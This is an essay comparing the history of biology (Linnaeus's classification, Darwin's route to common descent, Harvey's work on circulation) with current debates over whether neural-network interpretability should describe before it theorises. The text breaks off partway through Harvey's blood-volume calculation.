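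Editing a finished network is of limited help, because the edit can put the network into a state that never occurred in training, where it may behave erratically whether or not the edited part normally matters. In the interview, Saphra gives the example of image classifiers with neurons that fire strongly for only one class, such as cats. A network performs better when researchers stop it from developing such neurons during training, even though they look essential.

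Saphra nearly made the mistake herself. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers repeatedly from different random starting points and found that the models fell into clusters that handled new kinds of input differently. She suspected that training could trap a model in one cluster, but the finished models alone could not rule out that those in the worse cluster were simply slower and would eventually have left it. The team therefore looked at checkpoints, copies of the models saved during training. Models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly part of it as training went on, while some others did move to the better cluster.

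In the essay, she concedes that some claims need no history, since even ancient people could tell that eyes see. The interview contains a stronger claim, that someone who doesn't understand a model's origins doesn't understand "why anything works". The two claims are consistent if history is needed only to explain why a network works the way it does, and not how it works, a distinction she makes herself.

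Saphra wants researchers to apply their methods to several checkpoints instead of one. That means more description, though researchers would use an idea about training to decide where to look, so her advice is not quite theory first. Her biological precedent may even support putting description first. Dobzhansky was writing about how evolution helps people understand biology once they know about it. Darwin could not watch the history of life and had to infer it from living organisms and fossils. If catalogues made by people who believed in creation helped him do that, then "creationist" description was productive. Interpretability researchers have less excuse for stopping at description, because they can save checkpoints and watch a model develop, at least when they have access to the checkpoints. Saphra says that companies rarely provide this access.

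### Collecting inside the laboratory

Other scholars reject the idea of separate stages. Strasser argues that collecting remained essential to experimenters even in the period when experiment is supposed to have displaced it, and that they had reasons to play it down because experiments carried more prestige. He does not claim that people always mixed the two.

One of his examples is Frederick Sanger's work on insulin. Sanger was the first person to work out the amino acid sequence of a protein, using ox insulin. The sequence did not show which part of the molecule produced insulin's effect. Sanger found that out by sequencing insulin from several other species and looking for the stretches that stayed the same. Margareta and Birger Blombäck, chemists in Stockholm who studied how blood clots, travelled farther for samples. They flew to a reindeer hunt in northern Sweden, hunted seals, and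 later collected blood from kangaroos and sharks in Australia.

Experimenters usually study one convenient organism and assume that it stands for the rest. The molecular biologists Jacques Monod and François Jacob said that whatever is true of the bacterium *E. coli* must also be true of elephants. Collectors compare many organisms instead. Strasser thinks biologists need comparison because natural selection acts on what a structure does, not on the structure itself. Many different structures can do the same job, so biologists can seldom work out a structure's function from a single specimen. Physicists don't have this problem, because they take all electrons to be alike. On this reasoning, neural networks are more like organisms than electrons, since training also rewards what a network does, however its weights are arranged.

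These examples are good evidence that collecting and experimenting went together. They are weaker evidence about description and theory, because Sanger's comparison depended on the theory of evolution, which already existed. A stretch of sequence that stays the same across species is a clue to function only if the species share ancestors and selection has removed harmful changes. Strasser also thinks that today's molecular databases resemble the old natural history collections but do not descend from them, because most of the databases' founders trained as experimenters.

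Databases can also supply hypotheses. A biologist with a newly sequenced gene can search for similar genes with known functions, and a match may suggest a role that nobody had considered. Journals at first accepted such matches as enough evidence but later required an experiment to confirm them. Description suggests an idea and an experiment tests it, but the result then goes back into the database, so it is hard to say which stage the field is in.

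Strasser draws partly on the historian John Pickstone, who divided science into several "ways of knowing". These include natural history, experiment, and analysis, by which he meant breaking things into components, in thought or physically. Each had its period of greatest success, but new ways of knowing added to the older ones without replacing them, and a given piece of research combines them in some proportion. This picture is probably more accurate than a sequence of stages, but it is hard to refute because almost any episode contains a little of each. To learn about order from it, historians still have to ask which way of knowing supplied the decisive idea.

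### Exploring without a theory

The historian Friedrich Steinle and the philosopher Richard Burian both wrote in 1997 about *exploratory experimentation*. Experimenters who work this way vary the conditions one after another to find out which matter. They look for regularities, and often for the concepts needed to state them, when they have no theory to predict the results.

One of Steinle's cases is Charles Dufay, who studied electricity in Paris in the 1730s by trying one material after another. He found that a rubbed glass tube attracts a scrap of gold leaf, then repels it after they touch, the bounce that earlier writers had mostly ignored. When he held rubbed copal, a resin, near the leaf that the glass was repelling, he was astonished to see the copal attract it. He concluded that there are two kinds of electricity, one typical of glass and one of resins. Dufay's work is a good answer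 to Kuhn because he found the missing fact and formed a new concept by systematically varying his experiments, without a theory that predicted either.

The work of Jean Brachet, a Belgian embryologist, is a similar case in biology. Burian, in *The Dilemma of Case Studies Resolved*, describes how, in 1927, Brachet began studying where the nucleic acids, DNA and RNA, occur in embryos. Biologists then thought that DNA belonged to animals and RNA to plants, and his earliest work undermined this. An enzyme that destroys RNA but not DNA became available in pure form in 1938. By 1940, Brachet could stain the two acids differently in successive thin slices of tissue and roughly estimate how much of each was present. By 1952, a year before the double helix, he had concluded that DNA is in the nucleus, that most RNA is outside it, and that cells need plenty of RNA to make much protein. Burian says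 that no theoretical expectation about the acids' location shaped these findings.

Brachet's map is about as close as laboratory work gets to natural history, and it gave a clue to how cells make proteins before anyone had a good theory of it. But Brachet did have a question. Burian quotes Darwin's remark about the gravel pit with approval when he warns philosophers against studying historical cases with no issue in mind, so he evidently sees no conflict between needing a question and working without a theory.

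Jacob and Monod mixed exploration with testing during five years of work on how bacteria control the production of an enzyme that digests milk sugar. Monod believed that nothing could act directly on a gene, and Jacob believed that proteins could. In one key experiment, they let bacteria pass a working gene for the enzyme into others. The recipients began making the enzyme almost immediately, but about an hour later something new appeared in the cells and shut production down. According to Burian, some of the key experiments in this series opened up the study of how cells switch genes on and off without confirming or contradicting the theory at stake. The exploration came in the middle of a programme of testing hypotheses, so the work does not fit an account in which either description or theory comes first.

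### A physics and a biology of neural networks

Simon and colleagues propose a similar partnership for the study of neural networks. Their learning mechanics would predict broad quantities, such as how a model's error falls as the model grows, and leave the meaning of particular features to interpretability. Some results of this kind already exist. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment in training, takes a lot of computation to tune on a large network. A theory of how it should scale with the network's width lets engineers tune it on a small network and reuse the setting on a large one. The theory strictly applies to networks of unlimited width, and it does not fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary sizes.

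This theory is supposed to show when each of interpretability's working assumptions holds and when it fails. Besides the idea that features are directions, Simon and colleagues list three: that a mechanism sits in a particular part of the network, that each feature or circuit matters for only a few inputs, and that complicated mechanisms consist of simpler ones. The theory is also supposed to explain why mechanisms form during training, which is what Saphra asks for.

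In return, theorists get phenomena to explain. Interpretability researchers found *induction heads*, components of language models that locate an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. They also found that networks trained on certain kinds of arithmetic represent numbers as waves. Theorists have since built models of how both arise. Such discoveries also draw theorists' attention to the structure of real data, which classical theories of learning simplified heavily.

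So far, interpretability seems to have helped theory more than theory has helped interpretability. Simon and colleagues can name theoretical papers that particular discoveries in interpretability inspired, but they write mostly about what theory could or should do in return, and they still list a formal definition of "feature" as an open problem. Their paper is better evidence that description leads to theory than that the two develop together. Some of the work on the theoretical side is itself descriptive. They compare the laws relating a model's error to its size with Kepler's and Boyle's laws, which people established by measurement before anyone could explain them. When they wrote, no theory could reliably predict the exponents in the laws for model error.

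They also cite the steam engine, a working machine that came before the science of thermodynamics and helped to prompt it. This precedent suits neural networks, and it is awkward for anyone who thinks that either a catalogue or a theory has to come first.

### Where the positions really disagree

Burian wrote his paper in reply to the philosopher Joseph Pitt, who doubted that historical cases can support general claims about science. People who have a claim to defend will choose friendly cases, Pitt argued, and people without one can't draw a moral. Burian answered that good case studies yield local and fallible standards, not universal rules. By that standard, three histories from biology can't establish a rule for all sciences, but they do bear on seven disagreements:

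1. *Can people make a useful catalogue before they have a theory of the field?* Wilkins and Ebach say yes, and Kuhn would say only occasionally. The test is classification before Darwin, where the naturalists may have relied on a rival theory, such as a divine plan, or only on rules of thumb.
2. *Do collectors miss what they do not expect?* Popper thought that most people who dissected hearts before Harvey saw the wrong things because they saw what they expected. Olah and Jermyn count on surprises getting through. Anatomy bears on this, since historians can check whether the facts that Harvey needed were already in the anatomists' books.
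3. *Does anyone need to know how a thing arose to understand how it works?* The more sweeping versions of Saphra's argument imply that they do. Harvey is a useful test, because he had no theory of how hearts evolved.
4. *Can newcomers bring a theory from another field and skip the catalogue?* Wilkins allows borrowed theory where a neighbouring field is close enough. The physicists who moved into biology in the 1930s and 1940s show how close it has to be.
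5. *Can reasoning replace data once a problem is well defined?* The genetic code is the best test, since several very able people tried to deduce it.
6. *Is there any fact about which came first?* Strasser and Pickstone give reasons for doubt. The genetic code bears on this too, because theorists, experimenters and people who compared protein sequences (Margaret Dayhoff later published an atlas of them) were all at work within a few years of each other.
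7. *Does a catalogue keep its value when a theory arrives with different units?* If it usually doesn't, describing first is a gamble. The fate of Linnaeus's groups after Darwin is the historical test, and the record of feature catalogues so far is the modern one.

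## Classification from Linnaeus to Darwin

Carl Linnaeus classified flowering plants mainly by counting parts of their flowers. In the sexual system he published in 1735, a plant's class depends on its stamens, the male organs, and its order within the class usually depends on the number of its pistils, the female organs. A tulip has six stamens and one pistil, so it belongs to the class Hexandria and the order Monogynia. Linnaeus used twenty-three classes for the flowering plants and put plants without visible flowers into a twenty-fourth.

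He chose these organs for several reasons, according to De Meyer's *Nature and Taxonomy, Systems of*. A single plant can survive without them, but its kind would die out, so he considered them essential to the kind. They also vary little within a species and a great deal between species, and they are easy to see. Anyone who could count could find a plant's place in the system, and from there its name.

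But the system separated plants that are alike in almost everything except their stamens. Most members of the mint family have four stamens, two long and two short, which puts them in the fourteenth class. Bergamot (*Monarda*) and gipsywort (*Lycopus*) have only two working stamens, so they go in the second. *Botanical Specimens*, a nineteenth-century guide for collectors, cites both as plants that nobody could reasonably separate from the mints but that the system places ten or twelve classes away.

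Botanists called a system like this *artificial* because it sorts plants by a few convenient characters. A *natural* system aims to find groups on which many independent characters agree. The Cambridge polymath William Whewell said that both are systems of plants, but the artificial kind emphasizes "system" and the natural kind emphasizes "plants".

Linnaeus agreed that his system was artificial. The Hunt Institute's *Order from Chaos* says he settled for it because he thought naturalists did not yet know enough species to build a natural one. He also broke his own rules when they separated plants he thought belonged together. Nettles and mulberries vary in whether male and female flowers grow on the same plant, so applying the rules strictly would have scattered their species over two or three classes. *Natural history and information overload* (Müller-Wille and Charmantier, 2012) shows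 that he kept the two genera side by side anyway. The French naturalist Buffon ridiculed him for putting a tree next to a nettle to suit his system, without noticing that this placement broke the system's rules. Botanists today still place both in the same order.

In *Linnaeus' sexual system and flowering plant phylogeny* (2007), the botanist Birgitta Bremer checked how natural Linnaeus's classes were by looking up where botanists now place the thousand or so genera in *Species Plantarum* on a family tree reconstructed from DNA. Of the twenty-three classes of flowering plants, only Tetradynamia, whose flowers have four long stamens and two short ones, contains a single related group, the cabbage family.

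### The search for natural groups

Michel Adanson and Antoine-Laurent de Jussieu both tried to build a natural system. Adanson compared plants on as many characters as he could. Jussieu instead ranked the characters. According to Whewell, the number of seed leaves and the structure of the seed came first, and the point where the stamens attach came second. In 1789 Jussieu arranged plants in about a hundred families, many of which botanists still recognise.

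Zoologists regrouped animals in the same way. In the seventeenth century the English naturalist John Ray dissected a porpoise, which fishermen regarded as a fish, and found that it agreed with four-footed animals that bear live young in everything except its habitat, outline, skin and way of swimming. Zoologists at first classified the Tasmanian wolf with wolves and the wombat with rodents. Anatomists then noticed that these Australian animals had similar reproductive organs, and further dissection revealed other features that supported a separate group, the marsupials.

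Naturalists found it harder to say what made a group natural. Whewell wrote in 1837 that they recognised such groups by a kind of "latent instinct". Darwin noted in the margin of his copy that when people use such expressions, there must be "some great hiatus in our knowledge".

One way to identify natural groups without a theory is to compare classifications reached separately. *A Cladist is a systematist who seeks a natural classification* points out that naturalists such as Augustin Pyramus de Candolle were looking for natural groups before they had any theory of evolution. The paper argues that the right classification can't be known in advance, so the groups to trust are those that keep turning up whichever method people use.

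Agreement between traits matters because people can sort anything into nested groups, as librarians do with books. *Before Linnaeus and Darwin* (2026) describes how the Chinese physician Li Shizhen arranged medicinal substances in four nested levels in the sixteenth century so that doctors could find them. *The treeness of the tree of historical trees of life* lists branching diagrams in natural history books from 1555 onwards, and the earliest are keys for identifying specimens. Linnaeus's stamen classes are nested too. But sorting plants by their seeds doesn't make their leaves and flowers fall into the same groups. If they do, the groups probably reflect something about the plants.

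### Winsor's argument

The historian Mary Winsor gave the strongest case that Darwin depended on this work in the journal *Taxon* in 2009. Biologists usually say that evolution is the foundation of taxonomy, the science of classification. Winsor argued that historically it was the other way round, for three reasons:

1. By the 1830s, naturalists had established that species fall into natural groups within larger natural groups, and nobody could explain why. This was the pattern that Darwin set out to explain.
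2. Darwin changed his mind about species in London in March 1837, after specialists there had classified his specimens from the voyage of the *Beagle*.
3. The fossils and the geographical distribution that he cited as evidence became evidence only through classification. Nobody can learn anything about ancestry from a fossil without working out which living animals it resembles, or call a bird peculiar to an island without comparing it with the species known elsewhere.

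Winsor (2021), in *I would sooner die than give up*, repeats the conclusion that Darwin's idea of branching evolution came almost exclusively from natural history. If she is right, description helped produce at least one great theory, common descent, which plausibly could not have arisen without it.

### Why branching produces nested groups

A small example shows why descent would explain the pattern. Suppose one plant species splits into two branches. On the left branch the seed changes, then the leaf, and all later descendants inherit both changes. The left branch then splits into two offshoots. One becomes species C, and on the other the flower changes, then the root, before it splits into species A and B. The right branch splits into D and E.

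| Part | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | new | new | new | old | old |
| Leaf | new | new | new | old | old |
| Flower | new | new | old | old | old |
| Root | new | new | old | old | old |

Each change appears in every descendant of the branch where it happened and in no other species. Any two branches of a tree are either separate or one grew out of the other, so the groups marked by these changes must also be separate or nested. A and B form a group inside the larger group of A, B and C, and B and C share no character that A lacks.

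The seed and the leaf group the species in the same way because both changed on the same branch, even though neither affects the other. If characters were distributed among species at random, two characters that each occur in three of the five species would occur in the same three only one time in ten. For two characters that each occur in eight of twenty species, the chance is one in 125,970.

The same character can evolve separately in two lineages, as streamlining did in fish and whales, and a lineage can lose a character it once had. Some characters also occur together because an animal's way of life requires both, like sharp teeth and a gut suited to meat, so their agreement is much weaker evidence that animals are related. Naturalists before Darwin already distinguished *affinities*, the relationships that define natural groups, from *analogies*, isolated likenesses between members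 of different groups. In 1843 Darwin explained to the naturalist George Waterhouse that analogies are resemblances that two forms did not inherit from a common stock.

Separate creation doesn't predict nested groups, because it is equally compatible with almost any other arrangement. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's theory of evolution doesn't predict them well either. He thought life had a built-in drive towards greater complexity, which by itself would produce something more like a ladder.

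### What happened in March 1837

The theory that Darwin gave up was the geologist Charles Lyell's. Lyell held that each species was created separately, with fixed characters suited to the conditions of the place where it first appeared. If so, places with similar conditions should have similar species.

When Darwin visited the Galapagos in 1835, he accepted that species were stable. He later wrote a note on the mockingbirds there, which differed from island to island. He suspected that they were only varieties of one species, but added that such facts would undermine the stability of species.

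The note is undated, and historians long disagreed about when Darwin wrote it. Sulloway (1982), in *Darwin's Conversion*, dated it from Darwin's spelling. For much of the voyage Darwin wrote "corall" and "occassion". He went back to "coral" in late November 1835 but kept the double s in "occassion" until August or September 1836. The notes have "coral" once and "occassion" and its variants thirteen times, so they belong to the last year of the voyage. They also match eleven other catalogues that Darwin drew up for the specialists he expected to name and describe his collections.

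In January 1837 Darwin gave his Galapagos birds to the ornithologist John Gould. According to PBS's *Darwin's Diary*, Darwin thought they were a mixture of finches, wrens and blackbirds, but he learned within a week that their beaks had misled him and that many were closely related finches. In early March, Gould told him that the mockingbirds were three separate species and that many of the land birds lived nowhere else, though they closely resembled species on the American mainland.

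This was difficult to reconcile with Lyell's theory. If the birds lived only on the Galapagos, they had presumably originated there. But the islands are volcanic and have their own climate, so species made to suit them would not be expected to resemble American ones. The Cape Verde Islands are physically much more like the Galapagos than South America is, yet their inhabitants are entirely different from those of the Galapagos. The resemblance to American birds makes sense if a few of them reached the Galapagos and their descendants changed. Meanwhile, the anatomist Richard Owen found that the extinct mammals Darwin had dug up in South America resembled animals that still lived there.

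Darwin connected his conversion with these results. In his pocket book for 1837, quoted in *The Foundations of the Origin of Species*, he wrote that he had been greatly struck since about March by South American fossils and the Galapagos species, and that these facts were the origin "of all my views".

Hodge (2010), in *Darwin, the Galapagos and his Changing Thoughts About Species Origins*, thinks the change began earlier. On his reading, Darwin already favoured transmutation (the change of one species into another) when he wrote the mockingbird note, which Hodge dates to June or July 1836. Darwin assumed at the time that any full species on the islands had migrated from the mainland, so only varieties could be evidence of change on the islands. Hodge conjectures that Darwin's first doubts came from the distribution of birds in South America. Hodge agrees that Gould's verdict was decisive,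 because it turned Darwin's tentative opinion into a firm one.

The second and third parts of Winsor's argument therefore hold up well, as long as the second is about when Darwin became convinced, since, if Hodge is right, he first leaned towards transmutation because of his own rough classification, made at sea. The first part is weaker, because Darwin's pocket book mentions fossils and islands but not nested groups. Nested groups appear soon afterwards, in the notebook he opened that July, where he sketched a branching tree and used it to explain how separate genera could form. So the nested pattern probably did more to shape his theory than to prompt it.

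Darwin's collecting also illustrates Kuhn's complaint that people who collect without a theory leave out what later matters. Sulloway (1982) established in a study of the finches that Darwin did not separate his birds by island while he was in the Galapagos. He later had to use three shipmates' carefully labelled collections to work out which island most of the birds came from, and he got some of them wrong.

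### Transmutation without natural groups

Before Darwin, several people had proposed that species change, but they did not rely on natural groups to argue for it, and some doubted that such groups existed. Naturalists had long debated whether the gaps between groups would fill in once they knew every species. If so, genera and orders were human inventions. Lamarck took this view, and it suited his theory, since species that shade into one another look as if they could change into one another. Darwin was unusual in accepting both the gaps and the continuity, because he thought that the gaps between living groups were real but that species now mostly extinct had once connected them.

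Buffon came closer to common descent, although he believed that genera, orders and classes existed only in the imagination. His collaborator Louis Daubenton had described the anatomy of the horse and the ass, and their likeness led Buffon in 1753 to ask whether all quadrupeds might come from a single stock. He rejected the idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evolution to 1872*. He defined a species as a line of ancestors and descendants that can breed together, and horses and asses produce sterile mules. His example shows that a naturalist could think of common descent without accepting the classifiers' groups, though Buffon still needed Daubenton's descriptions.

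Most people who accepted natural groups either never considered descent or rejected it. Gould supplied the facts that convinced Darwin but did not draw the same conclusion from them. Hugh Strickland, another ornithologist, compared the natural system to an irregularly branching tree in 1841, but believed that it expressed the Creator's plan. The Swiss-American zoologist Louis Agassiz took the system's naturalness as evidence that God had worked out his ideas in layers.

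This shows that the catalogue contributed only part of the theory, which doesn't refute Winsor, since the catalogue could still have been necessary. According to Winsor, another part came from Lyell's geology, from which Darwin had learned to explain the distant past by causes that people can still observe. He applied this method to living things by asking whether the ordinary variation within species could, given enough time, produce the differences between species.

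### Macleay's circles

Classifiers could also find patterns that were not there. In 1819 the entomologist William Sharp Macleay claimed that every natural group has exactly five members, connected in a circle by affinity, and that analogies link each circle to others. His *quinarian system* attracted serious naturalists for two decades. Waterhouse tested it by looking for the analogies it predicted among insects, and Darwin thought it worth considering.

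A naturalist who expected five groups could usually find them by merging two small ones, splitting a large one or leaving a space for an undiscovered one. Macleay's followers disagreed on the number. William Swainson, one of the best known, held that each group really has three divisions and only appears to have five. Strickland attacked Macleay's system in 1840 and 1841, after it had lost most of its support.

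Although the system was false, it improved the way naturalists classified. Strickland credited Macleay with the first clear distinction between affinity and analogy. Naturalists kept this distinction after they abandoned the system, and Darwin later used descent to explain it.

Nested groups were better supported than the circles because botanists and zoologists in several countries had found them using different characters. The ranks of the groups were less certain. The American zoologist James Dwight Dana made barnacles a sub-class of the crustaceans, while Henri Milne-Edwards in Paris put them one level lower, though they knew much the same facts. Darwin, who spent eight years classifying barnacles and followed Dana's ranking, thought his theory implied such disputes, because if species have diverged by irregular amounts, nobody can say exactly how much difference makes a sub-class.

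### Did naturalists classify without a theory?

Linnaeus certainly had beliefs about species when he compiled his catalogues. In his early work he held that God had created species and that they had fixed limits. Hawks's *For Linnaeus, classification followed from the new idea that species were fixed* quotes at length the philosopher Ron Amundson, who argues that the belief in fixed species was fairly new. Before the eighteenth century, educated people widely believed that one kind of organism could turn into another, and some thought that certain geese grew from barnacles. Botanists rejected such beliefs partly because of experiments in which they returned garden varieties to the places they came from and the plants went back to their original form.

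Hawks adds that if organisms could easily change into radically different forms, a natural classification would probably be impossible. In that sense, a theory that species are stable did come before the catalogue, but cataloguing required only that species stay much the same for as long as anyone observes them. From 1744, Linnaeus suggested that new species might have arisen through crosses between the original ones, and he could still use his method of classifying in *Species Plantarum* (1753).

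Historians disagree about whether his beliefs went further. David Hull argued in 1965 that naturalists from Aristotle to Linnaeus were *essentialists*, meaning they believed that each species or larger group has a fixed essence, a set of features that all its members share and nothing else has in full. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr gave a similar account. If Hull and Mayr were right, these naturalists classified under a theory that made evolution almost unthinkable.

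Winsor replied in 2003 that this was not how naturalists worked. They carefully described one typical species of a genus and compared others with it, without requiring that they all share any single feature. Whewell defended the practice in 1840, saying that nobody can rigorously define the kinds of things in natural history. John Stuart Mill disagreed and wanted scientific naturalists to find definitions. Some people in Darwin's day did therefore demand strict definitions, but Mill, one of the most influential, was a philosopher telling naturalists to change what they did.

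Müller-Wille and Charmantier reach a similar conclusion from Linnaeus's manuscripts. Linnaeus began by reserving a space on the page for each genus and filling it with whatever he read about its species. He later used loose sheets and eventually paper slips of a standard size, an early form of index card. They argue that he came to treat genera as real because so much information accumulated under their names, not because of a prior metaphysical belief. Linnaeus also used his groups to make predictions. He hoped that silkworms, which eat mulberry leaves, could live on nettles, but the worms produced weak silk and often died.

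In a 2005 reply to Winsor, the philosopher David Stamos defended the essentialist reading by pointing out that Linnaeus and Jussieu both believed that varieties naturally return to the form of their species. De Meyer suggests that each side may be partly right, since Linnaeus could have held essentialist views in theory while ignoring them in practice. The evidence about practice matters more here, because that practice produced the groups Darwin used. Stamos's evidence shows that naturalists believed variation had limits, which is weaker than believing that every group has a definition.

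Naturalists had theories, but common descent was not one of them. Most believed instead that species were fixed, so they had no motive to arrange them like a family tree. This makes their nested groups better evidence for Darwin's theory.

### Huxley's census

Thomas Henry Huxley, who later became Darwin's best-known defender, thought classification should have nothing to do with descent. Darwin told him in September 1857 that classification ought to be "simply genealogical". Huxley answered that pedigree had no more to do with pure zoology than human pedigree has with the census. He wanted to summarise the facts of structure in as few general statements as possible, and wrote that for this purpose it was "wholly immaterial" whether species were fixed or could change.

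Darwin replied by asking whether, if naturalists knew the complete structure and line of descent of every human race, most of them would prefer to classify by descent, even where this put one race a little further from another than structure alone would. Huxley's answer has not survived. Darwin tried again in the *Origin*, asking what naturalists should do if a bear gave birth to a perfect kangaroo, but he dropped the example from the second edition. Huxley still had reservations about the chapter when he wrote to praise the book.

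Huxley's position supports the view that people can classify without a theory of descent, though he had little respect for the naturalists who did most of the classifying. His position also counts against Wilkins's idea that a successful classification needs a theory to explain it, because Huxley saw the same groups as Darwin and thought they needed only an accurate summary.

Darwin was right about what natural groups are, and biologists now define them by ancestry. But Huxley had a point about the order of work. As Darwin admitted in the same exchange, plants and animals have no written pedigrees, so naturalists had to infer descent from the structures they were classifying. This is largely why the older catalogues kept their value. By the time Darwin published On the Origin of Species in 1859, botanists had mostly replaced Linnaeus's classes with more natural groups, while keeping Linnaeus's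 two-word names and many of his species and genera. Darwin's theory gave the natural groups a new meaning without requiring naturalists to start classifying again from scratch.

### Natural selection and Wallace

The idea of natural selection has a different history from that of common descent, of which Darwin was already convinced when he read Thomas Malthus's essay on population in the autumn of 1838. Malthus argued that people multiply faster than their food supply. Darwin saw that if the same is true of every species, many individuals must die young, and those with useful differences will tend to survive and pass them on. Breeders, who choose which animals reproduce, gave him a model of how this could change a population.

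Darwin's sources for natural selection were not catalogues of species. Taxonomists described what members of a species have in common and often treated individual differences as a nuisance, while natural selection depends on those differences. Darwin thought of natural selection well before he did the descriptive work he used to support it. He later found that barnacles were highly variable, and in the 1850s he counted varieties in published floras to find out whether large genera had more of them. Patrick Matthew, a Scottish fruit grower, had published the basic idea in 1831, in an appendix to a book on timber for warships.

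Alfred Russel Wallace reached both of Darwin's theories independently, so how he reached them helps show which materials mattered. Wallace made his living by collecting specimens in the Amazon and the Malay Archipelago. He took up transmutation in 1845, after reading *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation*, an anonymous popular book by Robert Chambers, and then looked for evidence. In 1855 he published the rule that each new species appears close in space and time to an existing species that closely resembles it. He thought the rule implied a branching classification and ruled out systems that arranged species in circles or in fixed numbers of groups. He arrived at natural selection in 1858, when he remembered Malthus, who had also influenced Darwin.

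Wallace worked mostly with different specimens from Darwin's, so neither man's collection was indispensable to the theory of natural selection. But both reasoned about descent using species that naturalists had already named and grouped, and both drew on Malthus to reach the theory.

### Answers to the four questions

| Question | Common descent | Natural selection |
|---|---|---|
| Was there an earlier catalogue? | Yes, of natural groups, along with museum collections for comparison | Yes, but mainly of species, not of the individual differences that the theory needed |
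| Did the theorist use it? | Yes: Gould's and Owen's classifications convinced Darwin, and Wallace reasoned from related species | Hardly at all in reaching the theory, but Darwin used floras and barnacles to support it |
| Did its makers work without a theory? | They worked without this one, and most believed in a rival | They did not have this theory, but Malthus, who mattered more, had a theory of population |
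| Could the theory plausibly have come without it? | As a guess, yes; as a well-supported theory, probably not | Yes, since Matthew published the idea in a book on timber |

Whether descriptive natural history made the theory of common descent possible depends on what counts as having the theory. Buffon raised the possibility by comparing little more than the horse and the ass. But to show that whole classes of animals share ancestors, a naturalist has to compare a very large number of species, more than one person could have collected and described just to test the idea.

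Much of the *Origin* depends on the earlier classification of species. Without it, the chapter on natural groups would have no subject, and the chapters on fossils and geographical distribution would be much less convincing, because they rely on judgements about which species are related. The argument that selection can change a species would be almost unaffected, because it starts with pigeons and other domestic breeds.

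## From anatomy to physiology

Renaissance anatomists had an explanation of how the body works before they had good descriptions of it. The Greek physician Galen (129 to about 207) had a full theory more than thirteen centuries before Vesalius published his atlas, though much of it was wrong. This history doesn't fit the order one might expect, in which anatomists mapped the body and physiologists then explained what its parts do.

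*Galen's Physiological System* and *Milestones in Understanding Pulmonary Circulation* describe the part of the theory that concerned blood. In outline:

1. The liver turns digested food into blood.
2. The veins carry this blood out to the body, which uses it up.
3. Some of it reaches the right side of the heart and gives off impurities through the lungs.
4. A purified part trickles through invisible pores in the septum, the wall between the heart's two main chambers.
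5. On the left side it mixes with air from the lungs and acquires "vital spirit", and the arteries distribute it.

Blood made this journey only once, so the liver had to keep producing more. Galen did experiments as well as theorising. He tied an artery in two places, slit it open between the ties and found nothing but blood, whereas some earlier physicians had thought that arteries contained only spirit.

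### What the anatomists changed

Most anatomy professors in Vesalius's day read aloud from a book while a barber did the cutting. Vesalius dissected the bodies himself, and his *Fabrica* (1543) has more than 250 illustrations. Zampieri and Zanatta report in *The revolution of Andreas Vesalius* that Vesalius wrote that Galen could go wrong more than two hundred times in a single demonstration. He also worked out that Galen made these mistakes because he had dissected apes instead of people.

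Vesalius was slower to challenge Galen about the heart. In 1543 he marvelled that the Creator made blood sweat through the septum by passages too small to see. In the second edition, in 1555, he wrote that he had found no such passages and was "in no little doubt" about how this part of the heart works. He admitted that he had largely fitted his account of the heart to Galen's because he hesitated to propose a new one. *The Heart Renaissance* points out that he still believed that the liver makes blood and the body consumes it.

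Popper thought that most people who dissected hearts before Harvey saw what they expected to see. That is only partly true of Vesalius, who looked for the pores, failed to find them and eventually said so in print. He had no other theory that would have made their absence important.

His student Realdo Colombo supplied part of one in 1559, when he argued that blood gets from the right side of the heart to the left through the lungs. Zampieri and Zanatta think that Vesalius's doubts probably helped him. But the physician Ibn al-Nafis had reached the same conclusion in the thirteenth century. *Capillary-Mitochondrial Oxygen Transport in Muscle* quotes his reasoning that the heart's dividing wall is solid, so the blood must go through the lungs. He worked this out without the *Fabrica*, so the atlas can't have been necessary for that step.

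Colombo's route also left most of Galen's theory intact, because blood could cross the lungs and still end up as nourishment for the flesh. *The Galenic Heart in the Gothic Cathedral* says that the period's other discoveries about the heart and vessels also contradicted some of Galen's beliefs without undermining his theory as a whole.

Hieronymus Fabricius, who taught Harvey at Padua, demonstrated small valves inside the veins in 1579, according to Cabinet's *Harvey's Teacher in Padua*. In 1603 he published life-size engravings of them in *De venarum ostiolis*. He noticed that they always open towards the heart, but he believed that blood flows outwards through the veins, so he concluded that the valves slow it down. According to *Medical History from the Earliest Times*, an 1893 series in *The Hospital*, he compared them to river locks and weirs, which keep the water from running off too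 fast.

According to the same history, another anatomist, Charles Étienne, described valves in the veins of the liver in 1545 and correctly said that they stop blood from flowing back. This led him no further, because Galen's followers already accepted that blood in those particular veins moves towards the heart.

So the anatomists were already working from a theory. Cabinet cites the historian Michael Stolberg's finding that, after Vesalius, anatomy teachers at Padua moved closer to Galen's programme of linking the structure of each part to its use. Fabricius accurately recorded the decisive fact about the valves but explained it using Galen's theory, even though the fact should have made him doubt that theory.

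### Harvey's calculation

William Harvey graduated from Padua in 1602. In *On The Motion Of The Heart And Blood In Animals* (1628), he recalls that at first he could not tell when the heart was contracting because it moved too fast, and that he was tempted to believe only God could understand its motion. He made progress by watching the slower hearts of frogs, snakes, fish and snails, and of dogs and pigs close to death.

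Harvey saw that the heart becomes harder, smaller and paler as it beats, because it is squeezing blood out. Most anatomists thought it expanded at that moment and drew blood in. Vesalius had compared it to a bundle of willow rods whose sides bulge when someone pushes the ends together. Harvey also found that the arteries swell at the instant the heart contracts. He concluded that the heart fills them, much as blowing into a glove swells all its fingers at once.

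He then asked how much blood the heart moves. In a dead body he had found that the left ventricle, the chamber that pumps blood to the body, could hold more than two ounces. He supposed that it holds between one and a half and three ounces when full, and that each beat expels somewhere between a quarter and an eighth of that. To be safe, he also tried a single drachm, an eighth of an ounce, which is less than his own lowest assumptions imply. He counted only a thousand beats in half an hour, although he thought some people's hearts make as many as four thousand. The sum is then

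blood moved in half an hour = blood per beat × number of beats

and it gives these totals, in pounds of twelve ounces:

| Blood expelled per beat | Total after 1,000 beats |
|---|---|
| 1 drachm | 10 pounds 5 ounces |
| 2 drachms | 20 pounds 10 ounces |
| Half an ounce | 41 pounds 8 ounces |
| 1 ounce | 83 pounds 4 ounces |

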